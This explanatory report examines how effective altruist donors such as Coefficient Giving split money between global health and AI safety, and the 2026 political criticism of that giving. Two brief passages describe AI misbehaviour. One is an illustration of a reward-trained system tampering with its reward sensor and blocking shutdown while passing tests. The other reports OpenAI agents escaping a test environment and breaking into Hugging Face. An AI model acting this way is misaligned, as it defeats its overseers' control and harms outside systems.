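# Reputation, influence and effective altruist funding for AI safety

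## The movement, its main donors and what the dispute is about

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. It began in the late 2000s among philosophers and charity analysts who cared mainly about global poverty, and its causes now include farm animals, pandemics and the dangers of artificial intelligence. AI safety work is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, including loss of human control. A small group of very rich donors linked to the movement pays for much of this work worldwide and also gives heavily to global health.

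In 2026 this giving became an issue in American national politics. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, argued that organisations tied to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Some Democrats and technology investors also dislike the movement. These critics all suspect that the donors are buying a good reputation and influence over policy, though they often mean different things by this.

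### From a drowning child to a pledge

The movement's usual starting point is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when about nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Singer assumed that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad. He then argued that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it. In his example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter little compared with a child's life.

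Few people dispute that the walker should save the drowning child. The principle is more contentious because it takes no account of distance or of how many other people could help. Under it, a stranger in Bengal has the same claim on the walker as a neighbour's child. Singer rejected the argument that nobody owes more than £5 because £5 from everyone in comfortable circumstances would be enough for the refugees. Not everyone will give £5, and a person who knows this can prevent more suffering by giving more. He concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that spending the money on clothes to look well dressed is wrong, where most people would call it merely ungenerous.

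A donor who accepts the duty still has to choose among thousands of charities, and some do far more with a dollar than others. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher influenced by Singer's work, decided in 2009 to give much of his income to the most effective ones. That November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, and 64 people joined within a year, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*. Members pledge at least 10% of their income. The University of Oxford (2022) reported that by March 2022 more than 7,000 people had promised over $2.5 billion, a figure that covers their whole working lives. Giving What We Can says members have actually donated a little over $307 million.

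According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the organisers set up the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011 as an umbrella charity for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do good.

### The donors and their vehicles

The money for AI safety comes from far fewer people. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures.

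While they were setting it up in 2011, they went for advice to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends global health programmes based on how much good it estimates they do per dollar. The meeting led to a joint project, GiveWell Labs, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. GiveWell kept recommending well-tested health charities to individual donors, while the staff of GiveWell Labs had the broader task of working out what someone with millions or billions of dollars should fund, in any field and anywhere in the world.

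GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019. According to GiveWell (2017), the two now have separate money, staff and governing bodies, although Good Ventures and its advisers still cover up to 20% of GiveWell's running costs. For a time Open Philanthropy had two chief executives. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, oversaw AI safety, biosecurity and longtermism, while Alexander Berger oversaw global health, farm animals and scientific research.

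Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its communications director explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that many outsiders thought it was the same thing as Good Ventures, which was "a fair assumption given where we started" but no longer quite true. Berger wrote in the announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that it had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the change. The old name also referred to the organisation's unusual openness. In the early days, staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, but they stopped as the organisation grew.

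Despite its new name, Coefficient Giving still depends heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. In *Who We Are*, its staff call Good Ventures their most significant partner and describe themselves as its "outsourced foundation staff". When Coefficient Giving makes a grant, professional grantmakers are therefore usually deciding how to use Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

This report also covers three other sources of funding. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has funded work on AI risk for longer than Open Philanthropy has. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds that pool their gifts; Open Philanthropy supported it in its early years. For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's best-known donor. The giving ended when his exchange collapsed and prosecutors charged him with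 fraud.

### How AI joined malaria and farm animals

The movement took up farm animal welfare by extending Singer's reasoning. If distance does not weaken a claim to help, perhaps species does not either, and Singer had argued in the 1970s that animal suffering counts. Open Philanthropy funds groups that press food companies to improve conditions for the animals in their supply chains. It also makes more conventional health grants, such as support for late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine.

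The case for funding AI safety relied on two further ideas. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects; the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Together, these ideas can make a small reduction in an unlikely danger look enormously valuable. If a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation, more than most health programmes could save. This estimate depends on the number of future people and the change in extinction risk, and nobody can observe either.

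The worry about AI is that a system could be more capable than its makers and behave in a way that is incompatible with human well-being. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* points out that such a system need not hate people or have feelings. Karnofsky gave non-specialists an example based on how engineers train some systems, which is by sending them a numerical reward for good behaviour. A capable enough system could get the highest reward by altering the sensor that reports it, and by preventing anyone from switching the system off or changing it back. That would correctly solve the problem the engineers wrote down, and they might see no sign of this behaviour in testing.

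Open Philanthropy's staff began to look at global catastrophic risks in 2013. In 2015 they helped fund a grants programme, paid for mostly by Elon Musk, at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In May 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority that year. His main concern was "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

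Karnofsky set out the reasons for funding AI safety in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the three tests that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause. On importance, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and thought a serious accident or deliberate misuse could cause a global catastrophe. On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations working on the danger, most of them connected to the EA community, and almost no other large private funders. His main doubt had long been tractability, or whether money could achieve anything. He had changed his mind after researchers showed him technical problems that people could start on at once, and he thought patient funding could build up a field even if the first projects failed.

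Karnofsky's case depends less on longtermism than one might expect. He was writing about a 20-year window and about disasters that would kill or harm people already alive, so a reader unconcerned with the far future could accept most of it. He was also fairly open about its weak points. He wrote that publicity about the risks might prompt government regulation of AI, which he thought would probably be unhelpful or even harmful at that time. He also worried about an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisers and the EA community reinforced one another's belief in the cause. To test that, his team asked 35 AI researchers to talk and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers they thought likely to be sceptical declined, so the conversations could not rule out an echo chamber.

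### Who accepts the label

Effective altruism has no leader and no membership list. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement but does not direct it. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told a reporter in November 2026 that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present, but that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", since global health has long received much more money. People who answer the movement's own surveys accept the effective altruist label. They are mostly young, male, white and left-leaning, according to a 2024 survey cited in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

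Others close to the movement reject the effective altruist label. The best-known case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that the adviser named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president, among the people who built the EA network. Both reject the description. Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member, and Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology."

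Anthropic does have ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The philosopher Stock (2026), in a hostile account titled *Effective Altruism's big payday*, notes that several of the company's leaders have historical and personal links with the movement. The memo goes further and charges that the Amodeis built the movement, but having friends, relatives and employees in it does not amount to building it. Giving What We Can and Coefficient Giving name neither Amodei in their own accounts of how they began.

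Coefficient Giving also says less about the connection than it used to. In 2016 Karnofsky listed being "well-connected in the effective altruism community" among Open Philanthropy's advantages. Berger's 2025 announcement of the new name did not use the phrase "effective altruism".

Since the FTX fraud, the effective altruist label has been a liability, which gives people a reason to play down their ties to the movement. Opponents of AI regulation have a reason to exaggerate those ties, because they can then treat any warning about AI as the product of one odd sect. But in a poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and hardly any of them can be effective altruists. "EA-linked" is a poor guide to what a person believes, so it is safest as a description of ties that anyone can check, such as who paid for a project or who held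 a post.

### Four claims that people run together

The quarrel over the donors contains at least four separate claims:

- The donors want a good name.
- Their money gives them influence over research and policy.
- That influence is illegitimate.
- They use it badly.

A donor can seek a good reputation without having political influence. Hanna Berg, an invented example, made her fortune in shipping, and one of her tankers once ruined a stretch of coast. She spends $100 million a year on bed nets against malaria and has her name painted on every clinic that hands them out. Berg wants a good name, and perhaps she gets one. But no minister takes her calls, so she has no influence that anyone could call illegitimate or badly used.

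Suppose now that Berg dislikes publicity and is interested in AI. She funds a policy institute, which names her only in its accounts. Legislators read its reports, listen to its opponents and adopt one of its proposals, which works well. Berg has influence here, and on most views she did nothing wrong in gaining or using it.

Suppose instead that Berg secretly pays the official who drafts the rule. Almost everyone would call that illegitimate, even if the rule prevents a disaster and is exactly what a panel of impartial experts would have written. Or suppose that she acts openly and the legislature debates the matter freely, but her institute is wrong about the technology. Her influence is then fair, but the new rule restricts harmless products and misses the dangerous ones.

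Some of the claims depend on others, since influence has to exist before it can be illegitimate or misused. On a stricter view of legitimacy, any private fortune that shapes public policy is suspect because no voter can remove its owner. Someone who holds that view will consider any influence Berg's institute has illegitimate, however openly she runs it.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and answering one often doesn't answer the others. If Moskovitz and Tuna are entirely sincere, the charge about their reputation is wrong, but they could still hold too much power. Proof that advanced AI is dangerous would help to show that they spend their money well, but a critic could accept it and still object that nobody elected them.

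The critics of 2026 address different items on the list. Stock writes about motive, and suggests that people who reason in this way can easily persuade themselves that self-serving acts are for the general good. Sacks talks about influence, choosing words to make it sound illegitimate. The White House memo's author complains that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", which is an objection to their values and so to how they use their money. A Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company made much the same objection, telling Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs are crazy and dangerous.

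## How the largest funders divide money between global health and AI risk

Coefficient Giving's staff first choose causes, then compare possible grants within each cause, and then split the budget between causes whose results they cannot measure on one scale. They rely mostly on evidence when they compare bed nets with vaccines, but they rely far more on judgement when they compare bed nets with AI safety. The critics' complaint about values applies mainly to the second kind of comparison.

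### Choosing a cause

Coefficient Giving still chooses causes by the three tests that Karnofsky applied to AI, namely importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to a copy of its funds page on Longterm Wiki. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of what an extra dollar achieves:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage of the problem that a 1% rise in spending solves) × (percentage by which one dollar raises spending)

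The last term explains why these funders like obscure causes. To take invented figures, $1 million raises the budget of a $10 million field by 10%, but that of a $10 billion field by only 0.01%. If both problems are equally large and respond equally to a 1% rise in spending, the money does a thousand times as much good in the small field. The assumption of an equal response is the weak point, because a small field may have nobody left to hire, or it may be small because experts have looked at the problem and given up.

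The neglectedness criterion also counts against some popular causes. An interviewer asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, why it did not do more to protect American democracy. Berger said it did spend money on the United States, but that the problem was "not as neglected" as others (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). AI safety attracted support because it seemed weird ten years ago and hardly anyone funded it, and because Berger's colleagues thought that a small chance of an enormous outcome justified the attention.

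Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that AI safety now fails two of the three tests, neglectedness and tractability. According to the article, the problem can hardly be short of money when investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and it isn't tractable because nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe. The point about Anthropic is weak, because its valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn, not what anyone spends on safety research. A better argument is that Coefficient Giving itself has made the field much less neglected than it was in 2016.

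More AI safety research could still be useful without a complete plan. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that better AI models had made safety experiments more useful, and that the field was now short of money and talented people rather than promising research directions. In response, his technical safety team more than tripled its giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. However, this is a funder's view of its own programme, and it doesn't show how much each dollar improves safety.

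### Comparing one health grant with another

GiveWell has an easier task, because nearly all its grants aim at fewer deaths, less illness or higher incomes among very poor people. Its staff estimate how much good a programme does per dollar and express it as a multiple of a benchmark, which is an older estimate of the good a dollar does when a charity gives it directly to a very poor household. Otis Reid, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on global health and wellbeing, reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) that GiveWell put a recent $10 million grant for contraceptives at roughly 19 times the benchmark.

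GiveWell sets a cost-effectiveness bar, the least good per dollar that it will accept from a grant. The bar depends on the budget, because staff set it where they expect to have enough money for everything they find above it. In November 2025 GiveWell set the bar at 8 times the benchmark. Early in 2026 it lowered the bar to 6 times, which it thought might allow about $90 million in extra grants that year, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). An unchanged programme at 7 times the benchmark would therefore have fallen below the bar in December but cleared it by the summer.

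Coefficient Giving sets its own cost-effectiveness bar for its global health and wellbeing portfolio, which includes riskier work such as medical research and aid policy. In July 2026 it lowered this bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, as it announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). At 1,000x, a dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health grant meets this bar if it buys a year of healthy life for $100.

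A funder can compare the bars of two programmes to check whether it has divided its money well between them. If the last dollar does more good in one programme than in the other, the funder should move money to the better one until the two are equal. Coefficient Giving estimates that 1,000x on its own scale is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's bar was 6 times that benchmark, so its last dollar did about a third more good than a dollar at 1,000x. This was the main reason Coefficient Giving sent GiveWell so much of the new money.

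The conversion between the two scales is rough. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the two organisations' researchers assessed a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but roughly three times as high for its own. A similar exercise in 2022 found a gap of only 1.27 times.

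Coefficient Giving gave both teams' views equal weight and raised its "fudge factor" from 1.18 to 1.6. It also changed its estimate of how GiveWell's benefit is split between health and income. Together, the changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better. The staff warned readers not to take such estimates literally.

Two teams that both work on health and poverty and use similar methods can still differ threefold in their estimates for research and policy grants. Most AI safety grants are also for research and policy, and funders have no death counts with which to correct those estimates.

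### Splitting the budget between worldviews

Berger writes in the letter that staff try to equalise the value of the last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas", so they do not always try to do so across causes. In an older Open Philanthropy document, *Technical and philosophical questions might affect our grantmaking*, staff called their comparisons across causes "very intuitive and heuristic".

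Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, used chickens to illustrate the difficulty of comparing causes. Some people think a chicken has essentially no moral importance compared with a human, while others think it has at least 1–10% as much. Farms hold so many chickens that even 1% could make campaigns for farm animals look better than any health programme, but the campaigns are worthless if chickens have no moral importance. More research on the campaigns wouldn't settle which view is right.

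His answer was worldview diversification, which means splitting a budget among several moral and empirical outlooks instead of giving it all to the one judged most likely. In a 2018 update, quoted in Raemon's *OpenPhil's "Update on Cause Prioritization / Worldview Diversification"* (2018), he described a worldview as a "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) set of beliefs". Each worldview gets a "bucket" of money, to be spent as well as possible by that worldview's own standards. For instance, according to *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization*, part of a longtermist bucket might go to pandemic preparedness and part to better decision-making.

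In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed several considerations for deciding how much money to allocate to each worldview, including how likely the funder thinks the worldview is to be right and how much would be at stake if it were. He also allowed for "fairness agreements" between worldviews.

Karnofsky's case for diversifying rested on deep uncertainty about which worldview is right and on diminishing returns. The first $10 million in a neglected field can pay for the best people and projects, and later millions have to go to weaker ones. He did not rely on avoiding ruin, which is part of why investors diversify. A foundation whose grants all fail does not go bankrupt, so *Worldview diversification* recommends accepting risk when the possible good is large enough.

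Karnofsky also used the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules before they know their own position. He argued that people with different values would probably agree to give each outlook a share of the money if they did not know which of them would control it. He added two practical advantages of funding several fields: staff who already know a field can expand work in it quickly if it becomes urgent, and a varied portfolio appeals to more donors.

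Deciding how much weight to give the stakes is difficult. If the future could hold trillions of people, funders who multiply the chance that longtermism is right by the value at stake will give longtermist causes nearly all of their money. Fairness agreements between worldviews limit this, but no calculation determines whether the longtermist share should be 20% or 80%. Worldview diversification therefore explains how people who worry about extinction can still pay for bed nets, but it doesn't much help an outsider judge whether they have the proportions right.

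Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about whether GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants deserve extra money for diversifying the portfolio. Berger thinks they deserve a little, but Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already captures their benefits.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave more weight to the wishes of its donor Good Ventures, which has long wanted to spend faster. It also spent more on health because of its beliefs about AI. If transformative AI arrives soon and people handle it safely, the world could become much richer and need less health aid, so a fixed sum for health would do more good now than later.

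### A worked comparison

The following example is invented. A donor has $100 million and must choose between bed nets and AI safety. The nets save a life for every $5,000, so the money would save 20,000 people. The donor does not count future generations, only the 8 billion people now alive. If *p* is the amount by which the AI grant lowers the chance of human extinction, it does as much good as the nets when:

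8,000,000,000 × *p* = 20,000, so *p* = 0.0000025, or 2.5 in a million

The price of $5,000 is realistic. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant, made with Coefficient Giving, for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell thinks half of the nets would not otherwise reach anyone and that the grant will prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death prevented. This is an estimate, but researchers can run trials of nets, visit homes to see who sleeps under them and compare death rates.

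Donors cannot do anything similar for *p*, the probability that the AI grant prevents extinction. If 400,000 worlds like ours each received the grant, it would prevent extinction in about one of them. We have only one world, and if humanity survives, the donor still will not know whether the grant made a difference.

The donor can only estimate *p* from other guesses. If a $10 billion programme of AI safety work would remove one hundredth of the danger, and every $100 million contributes equally, then *p* depends on how large the danger was to begin with.

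| Chance that AI causes extinction, without the programme | Reduction per $100 million | Expected lives saved, counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 in a million | 80,000 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 in a million | 20,000 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 in a million | 800 |

Someone who puts the danger at 10% will think that AI safety saves four times as many people as nets, while someone who puts it at 0.1% will think that nets save 25 times as many as AI safety. The assumption that the programme removes one hundredth of the danger is just as uncertain. If it removed only a thousandth, nets would save more people in every row. The programme could even do harm, because some safety research also makes AI more capable, as Jacobin points out.

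Other choices affect the comparison less. Counting years of life instead of lives would favour bed nets, since most people who die of malaria are young children. Including AI disasters that kill some people but not everyone would favour AI safety.

Longtermism changes the answer much more. If the donor counts a trillion future people, the AI grant only has to cut the risk by one in 50 million to match the nets. That is a far smaller reduction, but the donor knows no more than before about whether the grant will achieve it.

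### What each cause has received

eNCA reported that Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism defended the movement by saying that global health has received "much more money than AI" for many years.

To test this, one has to distinguish between the amount a funder promises for a year before choosing recipients, the grants it approves for named organisations, and the money it pays out. A funder may pay a grant over several years or hold some of it back. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) warns that some of its grants carry conditions, such as an agreement with a local government, and that recipients who don't meet them may get less than the full amount.

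Over the movement's whole history, Robinson is right. *Historical EA funding data* lists $2.6 billion in grants from 2012 to 2022, including about $1.6 billion (63%) for global health. GiveWell directed another $397 million in 2024 and $427 million in 2025, which brings health to nearly $2.5 billion even without 2023. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Even if all the 2012–2022 grants outside global health had gone to AI, the AI total would be only about $1.5 billion, and some of those grants went to farm animals and other causes. Smaller AI funders would add something, but probably not enough to close the gap.

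The claim fits 2025 much less well. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion that year and made about $400 million in public grants for AI safety. Of roughly $840 million, Jacobin counts nearly $490 million for "long-term and existential risk" and about $150 million for global health and development. Its figures come from the *EA Grants Database*, a website that collects the funders' published grants. The risk category includes pandemics, and the database omits unpublished grants, but neither problem is large enough to put health ahead.

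Funding for the two causes looks more equal when GiveWell's other donors are counted. They supplied about $300 million of the $427 million that GiveWell directed in 2025. Adding Coefficient Giving's $150 million gives roughly $450 million for health, while smaller funders brought the AI safety total to somewhere above $500 million. These totals are too rough to show which cause received more, but health did not receive "much more" than AI safety.

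Such totals depend on which funders are counted as linked to effective altruism. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, first found a steady fall in the movement's giving after 2022, then dropped that conclusion when readers supplied missing data. One reader objected that many donors support the same charities without belonging to the movement, and counting them would probably raise the total for health.

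In 2026 both causes grew very fast.

| Year | AI safety | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million committed by Coefficient Giving | $397 million directed by GiveWell, from all donors |
| 2025 | $351 million committed by Coefficient Giving | $427 million directed by GiveWell, including $128 million from Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving on track in September to commit over $1 billion | $1 billion promised by Coefficient Giving to GiveWell's recommendations, with $373.4 million granted by 30 November |

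The AI figures cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and starting organisations. They may leave out grants for AI policy work, so the full sum could be higher. By this count, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August alone, nearly as much as its 30 grants on GiveWell's recommendations had totalled by the end of November. Including its other health grants would narrow the gap between its AI and health funding.

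In 2026, Coefficient Giving promised about equal amounts to global health and AI safety, but AI safety was probably well ahead in approved grants. In September, Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion that year. Over $1 billion for AI, more than $150 million for biosecurity and the full $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations would exceed that total, even before counting its other causes. Some of the GiveWell money will therefore probably become grants only in later years.

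In December 2025, before the promise grew, the allocation for 2026 was $175 million, and Coefficient Giving already expected that practical limits would stop GiveWell from spending all of it within the year. The large bed net grant will also take years to spend. Coefficient Giving is providing $212 million of it, partly from the 2026 allocation, for campaigns that run from 2027 to 2029. AI commitments also take time to reach their recipients. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

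Health could regain a clear lead after 2026. On 30 November Reid announced a further $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. Of this, $1.5 billion is for core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion is for malaria across 2027 and 2028. Together with the $1 billion promised for 2026, this makes $4.5 billion over three years. Coefficient Giving also intends to keep expanding its AI work, so the balance will depend on how quickly that work grows and how much of the health money GiveWell can find grants for.

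Coefficient Giving's promises have changed quickly and could change again. In July it called the $1 billion "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", but four months later it promised much more. It is spending faster because it expects other rich donors to appear, many with shares in AI companies. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says the amount of new money for health depends on what some very volatile assets turn out to be worth, how much of them the owners give away, and how much of that goes to health. Its staff think the new money is as likely to be far more than they expect as to be little or nothing.

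### Are the bed nets bait?

Some critics accept that the movement pays for bed nets but question its motives. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, argues that the founders planned from the beginning to use global poverty to attract people and then move them on to AI risk. Weiss-Blatt draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a "public-facing" movement that helps the distant poor from a "core" that cares mainly about AI and existential risk.

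The article's best evidence is what people in the movement wrote to one another on public forums:

- In 2011 a high-school student remarked on a forum that High Impact Career, which later became 80,000 Hours, always seemed to talk about "lives saved". An influential member of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, replied that this was exactly the right public face, and that the group should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk".
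- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an AI risk institute called MIRI, wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only insofar as it eventually brought more people into "the actual plot".
- Jonas Vollmer said in 2018 that his fundraising organisation gave priority to the long-term future, but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

The Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach in 2018 as a funnel, in which getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone along one stage.

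These remarks show that some influential people wanted poverty to be the movement's public face because they thought AI risk would put newcomers off. Several others in the movement complained at the time that this was dishonest. The evidence that the founders shared such a plan is much weaker. Yudkowsky did not found Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or the Centre for Effective Altruism.

William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, wrote in 2012 that new members usually start with poverty or animals and then "hear, take seriously, and often are convinced by" the arguments about existential risk. MacAskill was describing persuasion, but people who had been tricked would make the same shift, so the shift alone can't show which happened. In 2019 a guide for members recommended mentioning a wide range of causes early on so that newcomers would not feel misled.

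The spending figures are evidence against part of the charge. Donations to GiveWell for malaria nets do buy malaria nets, and GiveWell expects the programmes it funded in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, makes a similar defence and cites GiveWell's estimate of about 340,000 lives saved in total. If health were only a way to find recruits for AI safety, the movement could have bought the same publicity for far less than the 63% of its money that it spent on health over a decade.

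Grant totals don't show why a funder made the grants, though. Oliver Habryka, who helps run several of the movement's funds and projects, wrote that his main reason for not focusing entirely on longtermism was that doing so would break "implicit promises" to the outside world. A donor who agreed with him might make the same grants as one who just wanted fewer children to die of malaria.

The figures are also a poor guide to where the movement's people work, which is what the charge is about. Health programmes can spend large sums with few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health & Wellbeing Opportunities* lists eleven staff for a fund that has given away over $1.5 billion. The team can be this small because GiveWell does much of the research. About 70 people at Coefficient Giving work on AI safety, and the organisation says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on that work.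 AI is a much bigger part of the organisation, measured by staff time, than the health commitments suggest.

Small grants can also redirect many careers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, and it reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. In the grant totals, that first grant counts the same as $250,000 spent on bed nets, which would save about 50 lives at $5,000 each.

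Evidence about the movement's members fits the critics' account better than the spending does. The movement's own 2017 survey found that newcomers typically put poverty first and grew more supportive of AI as a cause as they learned more. Robinson also says AI safety now gets the most emphasis. Neither source shows how many of those who changed causes felt deceived, but some clearly did. One former community organiser wrote in 2020 that a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had seemed to have "a hidden agenda to push me to work on AI".

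## The funders' case for giving as they do

Even if the bed nets were used to attract support for AI safety, the AI safety grants could still be a good use of money. The funders argue that they are in interviews, grant announcements and explanations of their methods. They think that AI safety was short of money because those who could have paid for it had little reason to, and that private donors are free to back unpopular ideas, some of which turn out to be right. They defend their policy grants on the grounds that such giving is lawful and largely public, that their rivals can do the same, and that the companies building AI would have more say over the rules if the donors stayed out.

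### Why others were not paying

Economists call something a public good when people benefit from it whether or not they paid. Safety research is often a public good. Suppose a $10 million study would show developers how to prevent a certain kind of accident, and is worth $4 million to each of five AI companies and $200 million to everyone else. The study is worth doing, but no company will spend $10 million to gain $4 million, and each would rather let a rival pay. Governments have a milder version of the problem, since a country that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit.

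Karnofsky saw roughly this pattern in 2016. He thought AI researchers had little professional incentive to work on the risks, and that interested government funders seemed to "operate under heavy constraints". TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports Berger's view that building guardrails is a natural job for philanthropy because government will not move as fast and AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves. He described the grants as paying for public goods until regulators are ready.

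Recent news from Washington supports him. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is the small federal division that assesses the safety of new AI models. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its staff now report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be independent.

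Some of this neglect is deliberate, though. Nolan and Forlini report that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation because it fears losing ground to China and hurting the stock market, so it has considered regulation and rejected it rather than overlooked it.

The public-goods argument is also weaker for companies than for governments. Any company that sells AI agents wants customers to trust the agents, so it would pay for some safety research anyway. One of Karnofsky's reservations was that the AI labs might end up covering "essentially all relevant angles" and make his grants superfluous.

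AI companies have not paid for independent scrutiny of themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. The breach gave OpenAI a reason to want credible outside investigators, but it had much less reason to fund such organisations beforehand.

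In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Grants range from $200,000 for a team still testing an idea to $200 million or more for one ready to expand, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The organisers want founders to offer competitive salaries, which might draw people away from government institutes. Berger points out that these institutes already struggle to keep their staff.

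Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* compares AI with other dangerous industries. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance has auditors and deposit insurance. But governments run or require most of these. Aircraft makers seek certification because they cannot sell planes without it, and listed companies hire auditors because the law requires it. The comparison therefore supports regulation more than lasting philanthropy, and many of Tailwind's organisations will probably depend on donors unless a government makes AI companies pay for them.

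The field may not stay short of money for long. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. TNW cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. If they gave away 10% of that each year and 3% of the gifts went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The money depends on the listings and on share prices, so it may never arrive. If it does, neglectedness may be a much weaker argument for AI safety grants in 2028 than it was in 2016.

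### Backing unpopular ideas early

Coefficient Giving calls its approach "hits-based giving" and illustrates it with two imaginary $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, also an average of 500. A funder who cares only about the average should have no preference between them, but should choose the risky grant if its chance of success rises to 11%. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if the expected value was high enough.

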